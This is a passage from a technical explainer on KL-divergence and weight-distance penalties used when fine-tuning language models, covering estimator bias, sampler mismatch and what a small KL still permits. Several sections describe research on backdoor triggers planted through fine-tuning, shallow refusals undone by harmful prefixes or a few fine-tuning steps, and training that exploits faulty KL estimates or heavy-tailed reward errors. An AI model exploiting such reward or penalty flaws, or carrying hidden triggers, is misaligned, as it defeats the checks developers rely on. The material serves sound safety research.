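The extra term prevents negative values because ln r is never greater than r − 1. The calculation for the first token of the example follows.

| Token | π | π0 | r | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.588 | 0.212 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.809 |
| Average under π | | | 1 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

Both estimators average 0.511, the true reverse KL, but k3 is less noisy here, with a standard deviation of 0.30 against 1.10 for k1. It loses this advantage when the new model rarely produces a token that the reference model favours. If π gives A a probability of only 0.01, r is 90 whenever A appears, and the standard deviation is 8.3 for k3 against 0.68 for k1.

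A negative k1 on one token is normal. An average over a few samples can also be negative by chance, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*. They propose a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which replaces a random draw with its exact average. For a language model, the natural way to do this is to sum over the whole vocabulary at each position, which gives the exact token KL whichever token the sampler emitted. Both models compute these distributions anyway, but storing them for every position of a long answer takes a lot of memory.

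### When the sampler and the estimator disagree

Both estimators assume that the scored tokens are sampled from π. If the sampler only ever emits A, k1 is −0.588 however many samples are taken. The training code subtracts β times this value from the reward, so the penalty raises the reward instead of lowering it. On the same tokens k3 is 0.212, which looks harmless but is less than half the true KL. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other distribution, k3 stays non-negative but no longer estimates KL in either direction.

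Training can exploit such a bonus. Suppose a sampler always takes the most probable of 50,000 tokens, and the reference model gives that token a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the others. The new model could flatten its distribution until every token has almost the same probability, with the same token still just ahead. The text would not change. The true reverse KL would be about 2.3 nats per token, but k1 would be −10.7, and with β at 0.1 a 100-token answer would earn a bonus of 107. On these tokens k3 would be about 45,000, which would not reward the change but would be just as useless as a measurement.

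Hugging Face warns that top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, can cause this problem. The new model can flatten its distribution so that these tokens become less probable than under the reference model, but the sampler still emits them. Hugging Face adds that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the task.

A minimum answer length creates another mismatch, because the sampler ignores the end-of-text token until the answer is long enough. If the new model gives that token a probability of 0.9, only 0.1 is left for all the others. If the sampler then picks a token to which the new model gave 0.05 and the reference model 0.5, k1 is −2.3. Hugging Face lists minimum length as a cause of negative KL, but it describes the model as moving probability away from the end-of-text token, which would raise k1.

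Forced padding causes a similar problem. Code that generates several answers at once pads the shorter ones with tokens the model never chose. If the code scores those tokens, the model can lower the measured KL by making padding less probable. Leaving padding out of the sum prevents this. A sampling temperature other than 1 also breaks the assumption that tokens are sampled from π, unless the code applies the same temperature when it computes π.

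TRL prints a warning to check the generation settings when the measured KL turns negative. For training, Hugging Face recommends sampling from the full distribution, with no top-k limit, no top-p limit (which cuts off the least probable tokens) and no minimum length. In *Unstable PPO training*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user quotes the warning with a measured KL of −5529.82. The user had tried several fixes, including setting a minimum output length, contrary to this advice. In the same log, the probabilities of the generated tokens had changed by an average factor of about 2 quadrillion during the update, so sampling may not have been the only fault.

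Some developers want truncated sampling because it avoids training on extremely improbable tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a method that uses top-p sampling, records which tokens the sampler excluded, and excludes the same tokens from the model's distribution in training. In the example, A would then have probability 1 and k1 would be ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105, the correct reverse KL for the truncated sampler. k1 would still not measure changes among the excluded tokens, which would matter if someone later sampled from the model without truncation.

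Even with unrestricted sampling, the fast software that generates text and the software used for training may compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, corrects for this by multiplying the loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, with the ratio capped.

The measured KL can average below zero when the text is sampled from a different distribution than the estimator assumes. The true KL is never negative, whatever the weights, so if the average stays negative over many samples, the generation settings are the first thing to check.

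### Reward or loss

An accurate reading doesn't guarantee that the penalty acts as intended. Training needs the gradient of KL, and changing the weights changes both the estimate k for a given token and the chance of drawing that token. The gradient therefore has two parts:

gradient of E[k] = E[gradient of k] + E[k · gradient of ln π].

A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, as InstructGPT's developers did, or add it to the loss. In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number for each token, so the penalty's gradient includes only the term E[k · gradient of ln π]. In the loss, it includes only E[gradient of k], because automatic differentiation does not pass through the random draw. *A Comedy of Estimators*, by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), examined k1 and k3 in both positions, first in a small model with a known gradient and then in language models.

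The one-token example shows how much the choice matters. Let p be the new model's probability for A, with the reference still at 0.9. The table gives the slope of the penalty as p increases. When p is below 0.9, the slope should be negative, which means the penalty pulls p up towards the reference. The last column gives what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models with each version.

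| Version | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.1 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | −2.20 | −4.39 | |
| k1 in the reward | −2.20 | −4.39 | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.60 | +4.49 | collapse |
| k3 in the loss | −1.60 | −8.89 | stable |

In the reward, k1 gives the right gradient, partly because it can be negative. At p = 0.1 it is −2.20 for A and 2.20 for B, so A gets a bonus and becomes more probable. Replacing negative values with zero would remove that bonus. With k3 in the reward, the penalty is 5.80 for A and only 1.31 for B, so training makes A even rarer, although the reference model gives it a high probability. This may partly explain the collapse, which Shah and colleagues attribute to a biased and noisy gradient.

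In the loss, k1 has no effect on average and only adds noise. If the code takes several steps on the same answers, the average effect may no longer be zero, because lowering k1 then means making those answers less probable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a run that fits this pattern, on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps. The measured KL fell sharply below zero, the gradients exploded and the model drifted unchecked. The KL went negative because the estimate was in the loss, and changing the sampling settings would not have fixed it.

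With k3 in the loss, the slope is that of forward KL, though the penalty is supposed to be reverse KL. This version is widespread because it is used in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm that scores several answers to each prompt against their average. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call k3's restraining effect incidental. Multiplying the r − 1 term in k3 by any number λ keeps the estimate correct on average, but makes the strength of the penalty in the loss proportional to λ. At λ = 0 the estimator becomes k1 and the penalty vanishes.

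The error may be harmless when the two models are close. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a small β, and k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL as a correct gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with a large KL between the two at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

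Shah and colleagues found a difference between k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss even in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average score with k1 in the reward was 6 per cent higher in relative terms on mathematics than with k3 in the loss, and 19 per cent higher on the sciences. For Llama, the figures were 16 and 4 per cent. Part of the gap may come from k3 restricting the model more, because an equal β does not make the two penalties equally strong. Forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, and both versions did better at lower β.

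Most losses also treat each token separately. In the two-token example, choosing B first makes the models differ by another 0.368 nats on the second token, but a token-by-token loss leaves this out of the penalty for choosing B. Tang and Munos showed that such a loss gives at best part of the gradient of sequence KL. In their imitation experiment, a gradient that included the later tokens reduced KL faster.

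One way to correct the gradient is to differentiate Schulman's other estimator, k2 = ½ · (ln r)², which gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong (0.734 instead of 0.511 in the example). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes combining the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. Shah and colleagues note that, with fresh samples, putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss also works, because that restores both parts of the gradient.

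DeepSeek multiplies k3 by π(y) / πold(y), where πold is the version of the model that generated the answer. With this weight, the gradient accounts for the changing probability of drawing each token. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls the resulting gradient unbiased, but it is unbiased only for each token's KL, not for the whole answer's. The weight also fixes a weakness of plain k3, which produces extremely large gradients on tokens that the new model has almost stopped producing, as the slope of −8.89 at p = 0.1 suggests.

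Where the KL penalty is placed also affects answer length. Summing per-token estimates in the reward penalizes long answers more than short ones, and *ARMOR* gives this as the reason developers of reasoning models often put KL in the loss.

### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference increasingly holds back a long training run as the model improves, so some developers periodically replace it with the current model. Shah and colleagues, citing Bartoldson and colleagues, mention that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

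After a reset the measured KL starts again at zero, though the model has not moved back. For a penalty on exact reverse KL, the best possible model is

π(y | x) proportional to π0(y | x) · exp( reward / β ).

If training reaches this point and the developer then makes the result the new reference, the next round multiplies the model's probabilities by the same factor again. After n rounds they are proportional to π0 · exp( n · reward / β ), as if the developer had kept the original reference and divided β by n.

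The KL values from separate rounds do not add up to the total drift either. If ten rounds each move the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 by 1 in the same direction, the KL for each round is 0.5 nats. These values sum to 5 nats, but the KL from the original model is 50 nats. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep the original model and measure KL against it separately.

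Some recipes continually update the reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses an exponential moving average as the reference. In its comparison runs with GRPO, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises distance from the model that generated the latest answers. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. The models in these runs were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier abilities to protect. The penalty limited how far each batch of answers could move the model, rather than keeping it near its starting point.

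### Which recipes keep the penalty

Most RLHF still uses the KL penalty, but many recipes for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, have dropped it. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that many later recipes borrow from, has no KL term. *Olmo 3* also leaves it out, to allow larger changes to the model, and reports neither instability nor over-optimisation as a result. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics questions, reports dropping it because the model in training and the reference would not both fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

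Other papers keep the penalty in some settings. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength varies by subject and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *TEMPO* (2026), which trains models to make forecasts about the past without using later knowledge, keeps the penalty because early experiments ended in mode collapse, where a model produces only a narrow range of outputs. It does not penalize changes to fixed formatting such as field names. *MechVQA* (2026), on reading mechanical drawings, uses the penalty with GRPO but not with two other algorithms.

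A KL term in a paper's formula does not show that the penalty was active. *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on models that use software tools, includes a KL term in its training objective but lists its coefficient as zero. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* quotes a coefficient of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO widely known.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Details |
|---|---|---|
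| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | k3 in the loss |
| *MechVQA*, GRPO runs | 0.01 | low-variance estimator |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO baseline | 0.04 | distance from the model that generated the answers |
| *TEMPO* | 0.05 | per token, alongside the reward signal |
| *DeepTool* | 0 | KL term appears in the formula |
| *Olmo 3*, *Aryabhata 2* | none | no KL term |

These coefficients are on different scales. An answer of 1,000 tokens at 0.1 nats each has a total KL of 100. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is 0.1 if the code sums over the tokens and 0.0001 if it averages them. The penalty's effect also depends on the size of the reward, so copying a coefficient without the rest of the training setup can make the penalty far too strong or too weak.

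Experiments by Shah and colleagues give some support to both practices. When each update used fresh answers, lower KL coefficients gave better results in mathematics, and training without KL did best in a test on predicting what code does. When the answers came from versions of the model several updates old, as in large runs that generate and train at the same time, training without KL became unstable, but a small penalty with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss kept training stable.

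Dropping the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answers, because the check stays valid however far the model moves. But most of the reasons given for dropping it concern the training task, memory or stability, not the model's other abilities. A developer who trains without a KL term can still load the reference model afterwards and measure the KL on a fixed set of prompts.

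## What a small KL still allows the model to do

An accurately measured KL limits how much more often the fine-tuned model can do any particular thing than the original model did on the prompts used for the measurement. This limit is easy to compute, but it is looser than a small number of nats may suggest.

### The limit on a single event

Sort all possible answers to a prompt into those in which some event happens (the answer contains an insult, say) and those in which it does not. Let p be the event's probability under the reference model and q its probability under the new one. The reverse KL then splits exactly into three terms:

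KL(π || π0) = [ q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ] + q · (KL among answers with the event) + (1 − q) · (KL among the rest).

The last two terms are never negative, so the total is at least the part in square brackets. This is the data-processing inequality for a yes-or-no question. Grouping outcomes can lower KL but never raise it.

Raising an event's probability from one in a million to certainty therefore requires a KL of at least ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats on that prompt. The table gives the highest probability an event can reach within the KL limit for the prompt.

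| Reverse KL on the prompt | Event that started at one in a million | Event that started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 36% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 100% |

The same inequality applies to events the developer wants. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it to correct solutions of mathematics problems. If the reference model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and the new model solves it 90 per cent of the time, the reverse KL on that problem is at least 3.8 nats.

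Losing a behaviour adds far less to the reverse KL than gaining one. Suppose the reference model warns about a drug interaction in 1 per cent of its answers, and the new model never does. The reverse KL can be as low as ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.010 nats. The forward KL would be infinite, but only because the warning has disappeared completely. If the warning still appears once in a million answers, the forward KL can be as low as 0.08 nats.

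In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher talking to a student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, and the network's design capped its total KL from Mixtral over the conversation. With a cap of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and this was apparently safer than risking a negative reply. Most of the KL came at the start, because once a transcript contains a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. With a cap of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons.

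Over a transcript of 256 tokens, a total KL of 20 nats averages only 0.08 nats per token. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept the total budget the same, the average per token fell, but empty replies did not become less common, and with a budget of 20 nats they became more common. The researchers therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

### Prompts that the average misses

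The figure of 13.8 nats is for a single prompt, while the KL in training logs is an average over many. If the event becomes certain on one prompt in a thousand and nothing else changes, the average is 0.014 nats. An average of 0.1 nats would allow certainty on about one prompt in 140. The change may also go undetected, because a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of the affected ones, in which case the measured KL is zero.

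A KL penalty averaged over prompts without a trigger does not measure how the model's behaviour changes on prompts that contain one. Such prompts never come up in training or testing unless someone plants them. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 7B chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and another 100 that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 2.0 per cent of test requests without the trigger, compared with 1.8 per cent before fine-tuning, and to 82.3 per cent of requests with the trigger.

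The obvious remedy is to add prompts. InstructGPT's developers did something similar when they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning stage. Lambert writes this as an extra term in the objective, γ times the average of ln π(x) over pretraining documents. Raising that average is equivalent to lowering the forward KL from the document distribution to the model, so the term keeps the model close to the text rather than to the reference model. A developer can keep it close to the reference model by training on answers the reference model generated. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues did this with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness while changing its refusals.

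Each added prompt costs computation, and the penalty still covers only the kinds of prompt that somebody thought of including.

Another remedy is to limit the highest KL on any prompt instead of the average. A cap of 1 nat would keep the probability of any one-in-a-million event below 9.5 per cent on every prompt, however rare. But it would also block an improvement from 1 to 90 per cent on a mathematics problem, which needs 3.8 nats. Raising the cap to allow that improvement would let a one-in-a-million event rise to 32 per cent. Developers also cannot search all prompts for the highest KL, so they can check the cap only on a sample, unless it is built into the network as in the teaching experiment. In their theory, Cohen and colleagues define KL as the maximum over everything the agent might observe, which removes the dilution from averaging, but a budget of 20 nats is enough to make an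 event of probability one in 485 million certain.

The protection from even a strict KL limit depends on how good the reference model is. A model trained to imitate people gives some probability to things people would never do, because its data cannot rule them out. Ten nats of KL is enough to make certain an event that the reference model gives a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence, as their agent did. The agent was therefore probably further from human teachers than from the model that imitates them.

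One proposal is a "pessimistic" reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people being imitated gives it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, any agent within b nats of this reference is also within b nats of those people's actual behavior. However, nobody knows how to compute such a reference efficiently, and its probabilities can add up to less than 1, in which case the agent must sometimes stop and ask a human for help.

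### Wording and meaning

Reversing an answer can produce a smaller KL than a harmless change of style. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to a question 99 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise. A new model that always answers "no" has a reverse KL of 4.6 nats. Now suppose a longer answer has 100 places where the reference model is equally likely to use either of two synonyms. If the new model picks one of them 95 per cent of the time, each place adds 0.49 nats to the reverse KL, for a total of 49.

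Na, Na and colleagues (2026) replace KL with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between tokens (*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*). Moving it to a similar token adds little to the penalty. They report better results than with KL and related divergences. However, the penalty depends on how one chooses to measure the distance between tokens. Words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts, so a distance learned from text may put "yes" and "no" close together. Like KL, the penalty would then miss a switch from one to the other.

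### Where in the answer the change falls

A single KL figure for an answer also doesn't show which tokens changed. Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer from another model, then computed the KL between the chat and base models at every token of that answer. The KL was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

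Changing only the start of an answer is enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. Llama's chat model began 96 per cent of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent without any safety training. If a base model begins 70 per cent of its answers by complying, cutting this to 0.1 per cent can require a KL of as little as 1.2 nats at the first token and zero afterwards.

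The weakness appears when an answer has begun badly. Given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model continued harmfully in 51.5 per cent of cases. Reverse KL gives almost no weight to what follows such an opening, because the new model's own answers rarely start that way. The same applies to the reward in reinforcement learning. Qi and colleagues point out that a model that almost always opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

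*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training barely changes the model's predictions for later tokens. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives a high probability to the words that follow, so those words contribute little to the gradient. The paper's proof assumes that the continuation is nearly certain. The measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but stayed well short of certainty, so the proof describes an idealised case. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to stronger gradients at early tokens, and adds that early tokens influence every later prediction.

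Training can extend the change from the base model to later tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. KL from the base model rose at later tokens, and the rate of harmful continuations after ten tokens fell from 51.5 to 2.9 per cent. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. A larger KL was the aim here because the base model was the unsafe one.

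In later safety methods for models that reason before answering, the KL is distributed differently. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a KL from the base model that stays high throughout the answer on safety prompts and very low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before giving a decision. The KL between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades after it. The concentration of KL in the first few tokens therefore seems to result from particular training methods and answer formats, though neither paper's KL curve alone shows that the change was good.

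A developer who wants to keep existing refusals through further fine-tuning can limit the change token by token. Six gradient steps on harmful examples were enough to raise the Llama chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the first tokens changed most. Qi and colleagues responded by multiplying each token's gradient in supervised fine-tuning by

2 / (1 + (π(yt) / π0(yt))^βt),

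where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, and π0 is the safe chat model. They set βt to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as probable as before, its weight falls from 1 to 0.02 with βt = 2, but only to 0.89 with βt = 0.1.

After full fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6 per cent with these limits and 88.9 per cent without them. The loss in performance on useful tasks varied. On school mathematics problems, Llama scored 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7, while Gemma's score did not fall. The method also requires knowing in advance which tokens matter. If a model produces a long assessment before its decision, extra protection for the first five tokens would probably miss that decision.

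### Rewards with extreme errors

Developers also use the KL penalty to limit the damage from a faulty reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely at this. In the paper, the reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The outcome depends on how quickly the probability that X exceeds t shrinks as t grows. The error is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

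Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability that an answer's reward exceeds t to 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities among answers above the threshold or among those below it. If the average reward starts near zero and t is large, the average rises by about 10 or more. The KL is exactly the bracketed expression for a single event, with q = 10/t. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reward of a reference model's answer exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

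| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the KL needed for the same gain in average reward approaches zero as t grows. Nearly all answers stay as they were, so if the true value V is light-tailed, its average stays at the reference model's level and the higher reward comes entirely from the error X. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when V and X are independent and both light-tailed, the best model's true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided V has no upper limit.

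The proof shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. In one of these, Starling 7B, they searched for high-scoring text and found a sequence so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, though the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts. Light tails are not enough to make KL safe, because in practice the reward model's errors are not independent of quality. Other researchers have seen true quality fall as a model keeps optimising a reward model, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the dependence between errors and quality is the reason.

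Bounding the reward for each answer removes the problem with heavy tails. If every reward lies between 0 and R, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average reward to R · √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.0003 allows a rise of at most about 1 per cent of the range. Capping only the average reward does not help, since a few extreme answers can still raise it to the cap. But bounded rewards work poorly when extreme outcomes matter. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing.

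### Small changes that add up over many steps

When a model acts in an environment, slight changes in each action can lead it into situations the reference model almost never reaches. Suppose a patient's blood sugar changes at each step by a random amount with variance 1, and fine-tuning shifts the mean change by 0.1. The KL is 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, blood sugar is on average 100 units away from where it would have been, more than three times its standard deviation of 32. The total KL over all the steps is 5 nats, which is also the KL between the two distributions of the final value. The total therefore reflects the drift, but the drift can look negligible if the penalty uses the average KL per step.

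Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this pattern in a simulator of patients with diabetes. The reward favoured saving money on insulin. An agent that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy kept its actions close to that policy's, but its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise divergence between the policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of the states each policy reaches and the actions it takes there.

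In the glucose simulator, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand. Training with the best KL penalty on actions did not improve on this, giving −73.4 thousand, while a KL penalty on visited states and actions gave −48.9 thousand. Training without a penalty gave −599 thousand. Penalties on visited states or state–action pairs also did better than penalties on actions in the three other environments where the two approaches differ.

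Laidlaw and colleagues replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π0 − 1 over the states and actions the new policy visits. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared penalizes events that were rare under π0 far more. If an event goes from one in a million to certain on one prompt in a thousand, KL averages 0.014 nats, but chi-squared averages about 1,000. They prove that chi-squared on occupancy measures gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound depends on how well the proxy reward correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. In their glucose experiment, chi-squared scored −47.6, slightly better than KL. On RLHF it scored 16.94 against 16.81 for KL, a gap smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

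Occupancy measures are harder to use than action probabilities because nobody can compute their divergence directly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it from the output of a second network, which they train alongside the policy to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The penalty is then only as accurate as that network. The extra work has no benefit for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because the prompt is the only state and the whole answer is the only action, so the two penalties are the same. They differ when a model holds long conversations or uses tools, because its earlier actions then affect its later inputs.

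## L2-to-initialisation: what a small weight distance does and does not guarantee

An L2-to-initialisation penalty depends only on the initial and fine-tuned weights. It needs no prompts or sampled answers, so a rare trigger or a faulty sampler cannot distort its value. The same distance can allow a small or large change in behaviour, depending on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights that moved.

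### The pull towards the starting weights

The penalty and its gradient are

penalty = (α/2) · ||θ − θ0||²,

gradient = α · (θ − θ0),

where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The pull on each weight is proportional to the distance that weight has moved. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step removes a fraction ηα of that distance.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, complicates this. It divides each weight's gradient by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. A developer can add the penalty to the loss, in which case Adam divides the penalty's gradient as well. Alternatively, the developer can apply the pull separately after each Adam step:

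θ ← θ̃ − ηλ · (θ̃ − θ0),

where θ̃ stands for the weights after the ordinary step. This is decoupled decay towards θ0. AdamW, which *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) calls the standard reference optimiser for large language models, does the same thing towards zero.

Suppose two weights have each moved 0.1 from their starting values, and their typical gradients are 1 and 0.01. With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty's gradient is 0.001 for both. If the penalty is in the loss, Adam divides this by each weight's typical gradient, so the pulls are 0.001η and 0.1η, where η is the learning rate. Decoupled decay pulls both weights by 0.001η. In *Recall and Learn*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020) object that a penalty in the loss penalises weights with large gradients too little. Their optimiser, RecAdam, decouples the penalty from the loss gradient.

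The objection is only partly right. Adam divides the task's gradient by the same factor, so the balance between task and penalty remains the one the loss specifies. Decoupling changes that balance. Training settles roughly where

task gradient + λ · √v · (θ − θ0) = 0,

which is what an L2 penalty with a separate coefficient λ√v for each weight would give. Decoupled decay therefore holds weights with large gradients more firmly, somewhat as EWC does, although v comes from the fine-tuning data. A coefficient tuned for one version will not suit the other.

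A more serious mistake is to use the optimiser's ordinary weight-decay setting instead. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adding tokens for Indian languages to an existing model. The developers meant to train only the new tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them. They set the gradients of the old embeddings to zero, but AdamW's decay still shrank them by about 4 per cent over 8,000 steps. The score on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, fell from the original model's 79.0 per cent to 34.0. The developers blame the drift and now restore the old embeddings after every step. Drift may not have been the only cause, since a later run on Indian-language text alone reached only 50.0 per cent. The score returned to 79.0 when they also mixed in a little text to preserve the old languages.

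*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that weight decay towards zero during fine-tuning increased forgetting in a network that reconstructs images. Each stage of fine-tuning covered only part of the image, and forgetting probably increased because the easiest way to shrink the weights was to reconstruct the rest less accurately.

### How much KL a weight distance allows

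For small changes, KL is approximately ½ · ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ = θ − θ0 and F is the Fisher matrix. F has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it acts as multiplication by a single number, the eigenvalue. If Δ has length ci along the eigenvector with eigenvalue fi, then

KL ≈ ½ · sum over i of fi · ci²,

||Δ||² = sum over i of ci².

Replacing every fi with the largest eigenvalue, fmax, can only increase the first sum, so

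KL ≤ ½ · fmax · ||Δ||², to second order.

A small weight distance provides this guarantee, which weakens as fmax grows. Suppose F has eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, and fine-tuning moves the weights a squared distance of 0.002. The KL is 0.1 nats if the move is along the sensitive direction, with eigenvalue 100, and 0.00001 nats if it is along the other. Reaching 0.1 nats along the insensitive direction would take a squared distance of 20. A limit tight enough for the sensitive direction therefore blocks many harmless changes along the other.

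Fine-tuning tends to start along weight directions that matter for the outputs, where the KL for a given distance is highest. This is because a weight change that leaves every output on the training prompts the same also leaves the loss the same, so the gradient has no component along it. Random noise in the weights would instead fall mostly along directions that barely affect the outputs, because large networks have far more of them.

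Li and colleagues worked out where an L2 penalty leaves the weights if the task loss is approximately quadratic. Along a direction in which the task loss has curvature h and its minimum lies at θ*, the weights end at

(h · θ* + α · θ0) / (h + α).

With α = 1, the weights move 99 per cent of the way to the task's optimum in directions where h is 100, and 1 per cent where h is 0.01. The penalty therefore mainly prevents changes that would barely improve performance on the new task. If the old behaviour is also sensitive to a direction where h is large, the penalty does little to protect it.

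Chen and colleagues derive the L2 penalty from EWC by replacing all the Fisher entries with one constant, because they had no pre-training data to estimate them from. This assumes that all eigenvalues are equal. Even the largest eigenvalue depends on how the weights are written, and in the two-weight model it differs about fifty-fold between equivalent settings.

A model's behaviour can change a great deal when its weights move only a short distance. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9997 between corresponding blocks of weights. For two vectors of equal length, that similarity means the distance between them is about 2.4 per cent of their length, yet the training turned a text predictor into an assistant. Variants with long additional training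 on code or mathematics were much further away, with a similarity of 0.704 in one comparison.

It also matters which weights move. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of language models during further training on new text and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new text. A change to the optimiser removed 39.4 to 67.9 per cent of the forgetting in seven configurations, without harming the new learning. Correcting those embeddings after training recovered less than 5 per cent. A single distance for the whole model would not show whether these embeddings had moved.

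The bound also needs a set of prompts, because F is an average over prompts. A developer can compute the weight distance without any, but needs them to convert that distance into nats. An eigenvalue estimated on everyday questions cannot be used to bound the KL on a prompt that activates a part of the network those questions never activate.

### What the penalty covers that KL leaves out

The L2 penalty applies to every weight, including weights that affect the output only on prompts outside the training set, such as prompts that contain a trigger. However, a small change to those weights can still have a large effect.

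The penalty also limits how far activations can move. For one layer that computes Wx, a change ΔW alters the activation by ΔW · x, and

||ΔW · x|| ≤ ||ΔW|| · ||x||,

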